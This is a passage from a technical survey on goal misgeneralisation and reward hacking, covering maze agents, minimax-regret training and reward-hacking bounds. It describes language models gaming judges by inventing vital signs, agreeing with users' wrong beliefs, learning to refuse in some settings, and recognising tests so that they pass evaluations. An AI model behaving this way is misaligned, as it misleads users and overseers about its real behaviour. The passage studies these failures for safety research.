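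Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and the model chose A 94 per cent of the time. A model that always chooses A gets about a quarter of the shuffled questions right by chance. By the baseline formula above, Llama solved only about a tenth of the questions. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after the same training. Llama had more parameters than one of these Qwen models, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

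Questions whose correct answer is A can't show whether the model can still do the mathematics, because it can choose A without doing any. In the maze, by contrast, a mouse has to navigate to reach the corner. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at the written reasoning and counted answers where it reached the right number but the model chose a wrong option. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of such answers rose from 0 to 19 per cent under a check that extracts the final number, and from 6 to 66 per cent under a check by another language model. The two checks give very different estimates of the effect's size, but both indicate that much of the ability survived. The language-model check also needs a baseline, since it flagged 31 per cent of the answers of one small model that had trained on shuffled options.

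They also separated position from content by swapping the order of two options, one harmful and one honest. After training on "always A", Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. A designer who tested only one order could have concluded that the model had learned to do harm or to avoid it, depending on the order. Further training on shuffled mathematics questions repaired some models but not others. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 per cent of questions from other subjects, so a test on mathematics questions alone could miss the remaining preference for A.

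Barzdukas and colleagues designed an experiment in which lost ability could not explain the agent's failure. They first taught a small model a mixture of two behaviours: answering questions labelled "A" while refusing those labelled "B", and the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled "A" then raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, but reduced accuracy to zero on identical questions labelled "B". Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model to refuse, the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can select a policy that refuses elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

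Most tests on longer tasks have used goals that a person assigns in a prompt. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether agents drift from such a goal over very long contexts. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximise profits in a simulated stock market mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. These tests don't compare the assigned goal with any proxy the agent learned from its training reward, so an agent that keeps to its instructions may still have learned one.

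The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. In a game, a researcher can move one object while holding everything else fixed, and can calculate what a good agent would have earned. Developers of a large language model usually can't do either, because they don't know all the regularities in its training data and often have no exact measure of the intended reward. The language-model experiments show that the failure also occurs outside mazes, but the thresholds of 1 and 10 per cent come from particular mazes, networks and training lengths.

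A capable model can also undermine the test by recognising it. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. A maze agent's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, but such a model's behaviour could also depend on signs of testing. The model could then score well in every environment built to separate the intended goal from the proxy, and still pursue the proxy in deployment.

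## Training on the environments with the greatest regret

Testing can show that an agent follows a proxy, but correcting the agent requires training it in environments where the proxy fails. Domain randomisation presents those environments only as often as they occur in the training distribution, and in the corner task this was enough only when they made up about 10 per cent of that distribution. Alternatively, a second program, the adversary, can search for environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, and the agent then trains on those.

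### A game between the agent and an adversary

Let Λ be a probability distribution over environments, and G(π; Λ) the average regret of a policy π in environments drawn from Λ. The adversary chooses Λ to make this average as large as possible. The agent chooses the policy whose worst case is mildest:

minimise max G(π; Λ) over policies π, where the maximum runs over all distributions Λ.

This objective is minimax expected regret. The decision rule dates from Leonard Savage's work in 1951, and *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) turned it into a method for training reinforcement learning agents.

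The adversary may put all the probability on one environment, so the largest average regret it can cause is the policy's largest regret in any single environment. In the first section's training mix, a mouse that stays in the corner loses only 0.009 on average, because the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes. The adversary can choose only those mazes, where the mouse loses 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.01, training for average return may produce this mouse, but training for minimax expected regret can't.

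The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes this general. Suppose training returns a policy π whose largest expected regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve. Then the average return of π in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the deployment distribution, provided that it covers only environments the adversary could have chosen. The proof is one line:

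G(π; deployment) ≤ max G(π; Λ) ≤ (lowest achievable maximum) + ε = ε.

The first step holds because the deployment distribution is one of the adversary's options. The second step is the assumption about training. The last step holds because a policy that sees the whole environment can take the best route in every environment, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. For such policies, average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return, which gives the result.

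The limit does not depend on α, β, C or the proxy, so it also covers proxies that nobody has listed. But the proof is short because it relies on a strong assumption, that the policy's regret is at most ε in every environment. The first theorem's tolerance applied only to an average. Reaching the same ε in every environment may take far more training, or may be beyond current methods.

The converse is also true. If a policy is within ε of the best return under every possible distribution, its largest regret is at most ε, so it belongs to the set that the second theorem describes. Any method that guarantees performance this good under every shift must therefore find one of these policies, even if the method isn't defined in terms of regret. A designer who knows how deployment will differ doesn't need this guarantee and could train on the deployment distribution.

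Real adversaries don't find the exact maximum. Suppose the adversary settles on a distribution Λ whose regret for the final policy is within δ of the largest, and the policy is within ε of the lowest regret on Λ. Then

G(π; deployment) ≤ G(π; Λ) + δ ≤ ε + δ.

If the adversary gives the corner-seeking mouse only mazes with the cheese in the corner, ε can be zero while δ is 0.9, and the limit is useless. Low regret on the adversary's chosen environments is therefore evidence of safety only if the designer has a separate reason to think the adversary searched well.

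### When the agent can't see the whole environment

Partial observability adds another term. In the earlier example, the mouse goes left or right and earns 1 if it picks the side with the cheese, which it can't see. A mouse that always goes left has a regret of 1 when the cheese is on the right. The minimax policy chooses each side half the time, for an expected regret of 0.5 wherever the cheese is. If the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time in deployment, the mouse's best policy is to always go right, which still has an average regret of 0.1.

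Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the difference between these two figures, 0.4, the irreducible regret gap, and prove that the deployment loss is at most ε plus this gap. The bound is exact here because the minimax mouse averages 0.5 when 0.9 was attainable, a loss of 0.4. This is still half the loss of the mouse that always goes left.

A large gap in some environments can also let the agent keep pursuing a proxy in others. Suppose the adversary can present either these blind choices or ordinary mazes that the mouse sees completely. No policy can get the largest regret below 0.5, so a mouse that loses 0.4 in every ordinary maze by pursuing a proxy can still be minimax optimal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation, where the adversary at equilibrium no longer presents the environments in which the agent could still improve.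 Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest settling behaviour in the worst environments first, then reducing the largest regret in the rest.

The proof works for any restricted set of policies, so the extra term can arise from missing observations or from a network too small to behave well in every environment at once.

### Maximising the worst-case return

A designer might instead train for the highest return in the worst environment, which doesn't require knowing the best attainable return. This fails when there are environments where no policy can earn much. If walls seal off the cheese in one maze, every policy earns zero there, so all policies, including the corner-seeking mouse's, have the same worst-case return.

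Removing the unsolvable mazes doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.9, a maze with the cheese 25 moves away offers a return of at most 0.08. If no other maze has a lower maximum return, a mouse that behaves perfectly there and earns at least 0.08 everywhere else is optimal for this objective. In the maze with the cheese two squares to the right, it may go to the corner first and earn 0.387 instead of 0.9, because the detour increases its regret but doesn't affect this objective.

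Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this objective by giving the highest priority to the mazes with the lowest returns. In the corner task, unsolvable mazes grew to about 80 per cent of the adversary's selection for most training mixes, although only 18 per cent of the mazes generated with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. The agents did badly even in non-distinguishing mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from. An adversary that maximises true regret gains nothing by selecting unsolvable mazes, because every policy has zero regret in them.

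### Prioritised level replay and ACCEL

No practical method searches all distributions of environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations that keep a buffer of promising mazes. The first is a version of prioritised level replay from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. With the settings used for the mouse, it alternates between two kinds of round:

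1. In a search round, draw a batch of new mazes from the training distribution and run the current policy in them without updating it. Estimate its regret in each, and keep the mazes with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096.
2. In a replay round, draw mazes from the buffer, favouring those with high estimates and giving some weight to those not replayed recently. Run the policy, update it, and revise the estimates.

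About one round in three is a replay round. Jiang and colleagues argue for discarding the experience from search rounds because training on unselected environments can raise the policy's largest regret at equilibrium. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth of the policy's training comes from unselected environments, that regret can be up to 0.2 above the minimum. Training only on selected environments removes this possible excess.

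The second method, ACCEL, comes from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). It adds a third kind of round after each replay round:

3. Make 12 small random changes to each maze just replayed, such as adding or removing a wall. Run the policy in the edited mazes without updating it, and add those with high estimated regret to the buffer.

ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only slightly. For a mouse that stays in the corner, this holds for most edits to the walls, but not for an edit that moves the cheese into the corner, which reduces regret from at least 0.88 to zero. When the assumption holds, ACCEL can turn one rare maze into many useful variants, whereas prioritised level replay can only replay each one after the generator has produced it.

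Both methods produce a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own strategy. However, training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

### Two ways to estimate regret

The adversary can estimate the policy's own return by running it. For the best attainable return, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two options:

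- The sampled estimator uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that maze.
- The exact estimator solves the maze with a graph algorithm, which stands in for a better estimator than most tasks allow.

*No Regrets* (2024) proposes a third score, learnability, which doesn't estimate regret. An environment that the agent solves with probability p has a learnability of p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The table gives all three scores for the maze with the cheese two squares to the right and for a maze where walls seal off the cheese.

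| What the mouse has done in the maze | True regret | Sampled estimate | Exact estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the corner every time | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Gone straight to the cheese once in 100 attempts, otherwise stayed in the corner | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.010 |
| Visited the corner first and then the cheese every time | 0.513 | 0 | 0.513 | 0 |
| Failed because the cheese is sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

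The sampled estimator gives the first mouse the same score as one in an impossible maze, although the first is the clearest case of goal misgeneralisation. It detects the failure only if the mouse reaches the cheese at least once, which can happen by chance because agents in training choose their actions partly at random. Learnability also requires occasional success, and it gives little weight to a maze the agent has solved only once.

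Exact regret isn't a complete answer either, because it requires knowing which environments are solvable. *No Regrets* ranked robot navigation tasks by their failure rate, 1 − p. This worked well when the generator produced only solvable tasks, but badly otherwise, because impossible tasks ranked highest. Another option is to train a separate agent to the optimum in each environment and compare the original agent with it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this for requiring too much training when tasks take many interactions to learn.

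### What happened in the mazes

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator was robust when 1 per cent of the training mazes came from the distinguishing generator, whereas domain randomisation failed at that share. Some combinations were also robust at much smaller shares. Prioritised level replay with the sampled estimator was the least robust overall. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, and it succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

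That last figure is more impressive in absolute numbers. With the settings used for the corner task, an ACCEL run draws about 1.6 million new mazes, and only about 16 of them would come from the distinguishing generator. The adversary had to identify those mazes, keep them and make more by editing them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that, in nearly every case, the adversary chose distinguishing mazes far more often than they occur in the training distribution. This supports their explanation for the results and fits the earlier limit of βε/α on deployment regret. For β = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, if selection raises the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent and the mix of mazes within each class stays the same, the limit falls from 9 to 0.018.

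The exception was Keys and Chests with the sampled estimator, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing mazes have only three chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by luck, and the estimate of the best possible return is too low. In mazes with ten chests, lucky high returns are more common and the estimated regret is larger. The adversary therefore selects mazes that don't expose the proxy. Editing worsened the problem because ACCEL could produce more of these mazes, while prioritised level replay could only choose among those it had drawn. The problem disappeared with exact regret, so it came from the estimate.

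Even the better agents weren't minimax regret policies. By the second theorem, such a policy would have a regret of at most ε for every position of the cheese. The agents trained with more advanced methods handled more positions, but still had some of the blind spots mentioned earlier.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but not the cheese. The adversary could copy distinguishing mazes but not create one from scratch, so it failed when α was zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three other kinds of edit, which work as follows in the corner task.

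| Edits to the maze | Source of distinguishing mazes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and starting position only | Copies of any that the generator has produced | Robust at low α, but not at zero |
| The same, then one edit that moves the cheese at random with probability α and otherwise puts it in the corner | New ones, at the same rate as the generator | Less robust than the first version |
| Each of the 12 edits has a 1 in 12 chance of being such a cheese edit | Some copies and some new ones | Between the first two |
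| Walls and starting position, then one edit that always moves the cheese at random | New ones, whatever the value of α | Robust even when α is zero |

The second version does worse than the first because, when it finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, its edits usually move the cheese back. If α is 0.1 per cent, only one in 1,000 edited copies of such a maze still has the cheese away from the corner.

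Success at α = 0 is less impressive than it looks, because in that version the researchers had supplied an edit that moves the cheese. A designer who knows that the cheese's position matters could vary it from the start with ordinary domain randomisation. The adversary is more useful to a designer who can vary a hundred features but doesn't know which of them separates the proxy from the goal.

### What the search costs

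On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, a run in either cheese task took about 40 minutes with domain randomisation and 80 minutes with a regret-based method. In Keys and Chests, runs took about 60 and 110 minutes. All methods used the same number of steps to update the policy, but the regret-based methods' search and editing rounds roughly tripled the number of steps simulated. The running time only about doubled because those rounds skip the updates. For a robot that learns in the real world, the number of steps would matter more than the processor time.

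The extra computation doesn't explain the results by itself. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation was less robust at low α after 1.5 billion training steps than most of the regret-based methods after 200 million. The experiments took about 3,900 processor-hours in total, and the mazes were small enough to solve exactly.

### Unreachable environments and wrong rewards

The guarantee covers only the environments that the adversary can choose. Training in a simulator without rain can't reveal that a driving policy fails in rain, and the theorem doesn't limit the policy's regret in a deployment where it rains. With prioritised level replay, the adversary can in practice choose from even fewer environments than the simulator can produce, because it is restricted to those the generator happens to draw.

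Errors in the reward become more dangerous when the search reaches more widely. Suppose that, in one maze in 10,000, a fault in the reward function gives the point for reaching the corner and nothing for the cheese. If the corner is four moves away in such a maze, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has a measured regret of 0.729. Under domain randomisation, this adds only about 0.00007 to the mouse's average regret, far less than a tolerance of 0.01, so training may still produce this mouse. Minimax training can't, because 0.729 exceeds the tolerance. The adversary would find the faulty mazes, replay them and train the mouse to go to the corner.

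The mouse could well learn to do this in other mazes too, because its network trains on the faulty ones thousands of times more often than they naturally occur. In theory, it could learn to do this only in the faulty mazes, which would limit the damage.

A version of the earlier per-step argument shows that the true deployment loss is at most ε + 2h if the measured return of every policy in every environment is wrong by at most h. A fault in a single environment can make h large, even if that environment is rare. Minimax training therefore requires a reward that is accurate everywhere in the space, including in strange environments that no human has checked.

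*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, applying the same idea to uncertainty about the reward. Its method assumes a particular correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and that assumption may be wrong. An adversary could instead choose the correlation that gives the policy the greatest regret, using a version of prioritised level replay to sample candidates. The paper notes that estimating how often the policy visits each state remains difficult.

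### Newer estimators and environment generators

Most recent work on these methods aims at capability, meaning success in unfamiliar environments. The experiments described below measured capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, address the kind of estimation failure that hurt ACCEL in Keys and Chests. They study mazes where a locked door only occasionally blocks the way to the goal, so levels that require the key are rare. One common estimator, the positive value loss, gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than its critic predicted, but on hard levels the agent usually does worse than predicted. Their estimator compares the highest value the critic predicts along the agent's path with what the agent goes on to achieve.

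This could in principle detect a mouse that never finds the cheese. If the critic predicts a reward near the corner and none arrives, the estimated regret is high even if the mouse has never reached the cheese by luck. But Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. This rule would also exclude every maze in which the mouse always stays in the corner. Their second proposal builds each maze while the agent explores it, which makes it easier to train a generator that produces hard levels directly. The method helped most in large environments.

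*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores each level without estimating regret. It makes a trial update on the level and uses the squared size of the change in the policy's parameters as the score. On unfamiliar mazes, the average over the middle half of its results was 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest rival method. A large update shows that a level changes the agent but doesn't show that the agent does badly there, so the score has no direct connection to the minimax guarantee.

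Well-chosen environments help only if the agent can still learn from them. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents on simulated physics tasks and found that prioritised level replay kept giving high priority to complex levels that the agent rarely solved. They improved the results of prioritised level replay, ACCEL and a learnability-based method by limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it predicts value, without changing the selection rules. When they extended training on simple levels from two to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined, while the return of the agent with these changes kept rising. In terms of the second theorem, a better adversary reduces δ, but ε depends on the learner.

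Part of the apparent benefit of selection may simply come from an easy start. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 training schemes on five simulated four-legged robots. These are the success rates for one of the robots, the Unitree Go1.

| Training terrain | Success on random terrain of low difficulty | Success on types of terrain absent from training |
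|---|---|---|
| Random, full range of difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Prioritised level replay, full range | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 53.7% | 45.1% |

Training on easy terrain without any selection beat both regret-based methods on the random levels, though ACCEL did better on the unfamiliar types of terrain. No scheme was among the best for every robot and every set of terrain. An easy start can't explain the maze results in the same way, because the regret-based methods and domain randomisation drew their new mazes from the same distribution, and the measured share of distinguishing mazes rose when mazes were selected.

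Other work extends what the adversary can vary. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) lets it change both the maze and the agent's instructions. Most random pairs of instruction and maze were impossible, and agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Selecting pairs by regret produced ones that agents could learn from. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write the code for both the environments and the policies. In a simulated town not seen in training, COvolve's mixture of driving policies scored 0.71, against 0.62 for the latest policy alone, though with only two runs of each.

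An adversary that writes its own environments might find distinguishing cases that no hand-written edit would produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries, so this kind of training could improve along with the agents it corrects. But a more capable adversary would also be better at finding faults in the reward, and there would be more faults to find if the designer wrote a separate reward function for each generated environment.

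## Limiting the loss when training cannot cover every environment

A designer whose simulator has no rain, or whose reward is flawed, can't rely on adversarial training alone. The table compares four other responses.

| Response | What the designer needs | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy close to a trusted one | A competent trusted policy, and a limit on how far the proxy departs from the intended reward | A result no worse than the trusted policy's | Good behaviour that the trusted policy rarely shows |
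| Label outputs that the optimised policy may produce | Experts, and a range for the reward model's possible errors | A limit on regret that shrinks as labels remove errors | Expert time and an extra round of optimisation |
| Act cautiously when the reward is uncertain | Candidate rewards, or margins of error, that include the truth | The best attainable worst case | Good options with little data |
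| Ask an expert in unfamiliar situations | An expert during deployment, and a way to detect unfamiliarity | Performance close to the expert's | Expert time throughout deployment |

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to have a correlation, r, with the intended reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as a case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever create this situation.

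Their theorem limits how bad this can get. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. If a new policy raises the proxy by m on this scale, it changes the intended reward by at least

(m − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of w − 1 over the new policy's visits, where w is the new policy's visit frequency for a state–action pair divided by the base policy's. It equals the coverage coefficient κ minus 1 when the data are the base policy's visits.

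The proof splits the proxy into r times the intended reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error e. Under the base policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1. Under the new policy, its mean is at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Solving for the intended reward gives the bound.

Suppose the chatbot that invents a quotation in 0.01 per cent of its responses earns an average reward of 0.5 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model scores those others correctly. Invented quotations still have an intended reward of 0 but receive a score of 1. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.995. A policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2 must improve the intended reward by at least 0.86 standard deviations. A policy that produces only invented quotations has m = 4.99, but its χ² is 9,999, so the bound allows a fall of 5.01 standard deviations, close to the actual fall of 4.99.

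A designer can train a policy to maximise the bound, which means maximising the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². If r is correct and the designer can measure χ², a policy that maximises the bound can't do worse than the base policy, because the bound is zero for the base policy.

Chatbot training usually penalises the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained and reference policies instead. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures when a chatbot gives a single response, but not over many steps. In a diabetes treatment simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a lower bound on the change in intended reward.

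They compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median intended return, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
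| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks, but how much of the possible improvement it kept varied. It achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the intended reward in the glucose task, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and a policy that stays near the base policy can do little to reduce it. The figures are also optimistic, because the researchers used the intended reward to select the best strength for each penalty, and a designer without that reward would have to guess the strength.

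### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

KL divergence averages the logarithm of w, while χ² averages w − 1. For a response that becomes 22,000 times as likely (w = 22,000), the value being averaged is about 10 under KL and about 22,000 under χ². *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this difference can be decisive if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

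Suppose the error under the original policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and keeps the other probabilities in the same proportion to one another.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Rise in average score | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

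The policy gains about 15 points in every row while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, nearly all responses are unchanged, so the intended reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can in this way reach any score at any KL divergence above zero. A limit on χ² would exclude these policies, because the rise in score can't exceed the standard deviation of the error times √χ². But this bound requires a finite standard deviation, which some heavy-tailed errors don't have.

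This result is also about which policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more often raise both the score and the divergence, which may also raise the intended reward. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then give up quality to make its rare errors more extreme.

If errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps the rise in score small. If they are also independent of the intended reward, and that reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the intended reward without limit. Independence is a strong condition. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error, so selecting for extreme scores returns responses of average quality.

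To check whether errors are light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 text samples with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input in 1 per cent of cases would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

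Clipping scores to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a huge one if both fell below the range. Clipping is also not sufficient, because under a weak KL penalty a language model can still fill most of its output with invented quotations, even though their scores all lie between 0 and 1.

### The worst reward with the same correlation

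*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy against an adversary that picks the worst of all rewards with correlation r to the proxy. The adversary's choice has an exact formula, and the change in intended reward is at least

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

This improves on the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues because it splits the intended reward into a part that follows the proxy and an error, while their bound splits the proxy into a part that follows the intended reward and an error. Here the error is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the policy's shift that raises the proxy can't also lower the intended reward through the error. For the policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.86 to 0.90 standard deviations.

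For a policy that raises the proxy, both bounds are positive exactly when m² > (1 − r²) × χ². The robust bound therefore doesn't certify any more policies as improvements, but it ranks policies by their exact worst case. Neither bound applies in states that the base policy never visits, where the adversary could make the reward arbitrarily low.

In experiments on the same five environments, the robust policies had better worst-case returns than those trained by the earlier method, and their intended returns were still competitive. The worst-case improvement is partly expected, because the new method maximises the worst-case score. Both methods also train a second network to estimate w. A clearer practical finding is that training this network for longer made even the earlier method visit fewer states outside the base policy's experience.

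The designer still has to choose r. The researchers chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 for their experiments by comparing worst-case returns. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features also computes which weights would hurt the policy most. The variant's advantage shrank when the evaluation used features absent from training.

### Stopping before the true return falls

Another way to stay near a starting policy is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a geometric rule for when to stop. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in space, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in that direction.

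Suppose an agent makes x visits to room A and y visits to room B. A visit to A takes twice as long as a visit to B, and the agent's limited time requires 2x + y ≤ 6. The proxy gives 1 point for a visit to either room, while the intended reward gives 1 for room A and 0.2 for room B. Optimisation starts from one visit to each room and follows the steepest rise in the proxy.

| Stage | Visits to A | Visits to B | Proxy return | Intended return |
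|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Time limit reached | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Proxy's optimum | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |

At first the agent adds visits to both rooms, and the proxy and intended returns both rise. Once it reaches the time limit, it can raise the proxy return only by moving along that boundary, replacing one visit to A with two to B. Each replacement lowers the intended return by 0.6. More generally, if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards higher proxy reward also raises the intended return until a boundary forces a change of direction. Each further boundary brings another risk that the intended return will fall.

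The rule uses an upper limit θ on that angle. Training stops when the next stretch would raise the proxy return, per unit of distance, by less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the proxy's length is 1.41 and the angle is about 34 degrees, so the threshold is 0.78. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.45, so training stops at two visits to each room. If steepest ascent produced the path, the stopping point also has the best worst-case return on the path over all rewards of a given size within angle θ of the proxy.

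The agent would have earned 3 by visiting A three times, so stopping early loses 0.6, whereas fully optimizing the proxy would have lost 1.8.

Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxies in 30,400 cases across small environments and found that the intended return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall. If the true angle is larger than θ, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

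### Labelling what the optimised policy will produce

A designer who can pay for labels can correct the proxy's errors instead of avoiding them. As the chatbot example showed, labels on ordinary responses rarely cover the invented quotations. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask which responses are most worth labelling before the final round of training.

Let h be the intended reward, j the cheap judge that scores responses, and r̂ the judge after correction. Experts label responses drawn from a query distribution ρ, which the designer chooses. The limit described earlier, for regret that includes the KL penalty, then becomes

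regret ≤ C(ρ) × (variance of h − r̂ under ρ)/(2λ).

The coverage factor C(ρ) is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any policy that training might produce and its probability under ρ. The possible policies come from a set of candidate rewards, which must include h, r̂ and all weighted averages of the two.

The envelope distribution makes C(ρ) as small as possible. It gives each response its highest probability under any of the possible policies, divided by the sum of those highest probabilities so that the total is 1. For example, if there are three responses and the two possible policies are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the highest probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8. They add up to 1.7, so the envelope is roughly (0.47, 0.06, 0.47) and C is 1.7. Sampling from the first policy alone would make C equal to 8. No distribution can make C smaller than 1.7, because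 each response's probability must be at least its highest probability under the policies divided by C, and these minimums add up to 1.7/C, which can't exceed 1.

For a chatbot nobody can list the possible policies, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that h and r̂ both differ from j by a limited amount. M limits the standard deviation of the difference and S limits its range. If p is a response's probability under the policy optimised for the uncorrected judge, its weight in the envelope is

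p/(p + (1 − p) × exp(−σ/λ)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S.

With λ = 0.25, M = 0.1 and S = 1, this multiplies a probability of 0.0001 by 54 and a probability of 0.5 by only 1.4. In practice, the designer trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, samples responses from the policy, and is more likely to keep the rare ones. The policy already tends to produce responses that the judge overrates, and the reweighting spreads the labels over more of them.

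In the first experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored their completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs, including invented ones. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference ratings in place of physicians.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
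|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the damage, but the trained model's reference rating was barely higher than the original's. The results are averages over three runs.

The second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had voiced a wrong belief, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the right answer or the user's. Its error rate was 3.1 per cent before optimisation against the judge and 37.7 per cent afterwards. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33 per cent, but with 256 envelope labels it fell to 2.1 per cent. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. Each label corrected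 only the answer it was applied to, so the experiment tests the choice of which answers to label but not how well a correction generalises.

Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a designer typically can't verify the assumption about h. If the judge is wrong by more than S on some response, the envelope may give that response too little weight.

### Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain

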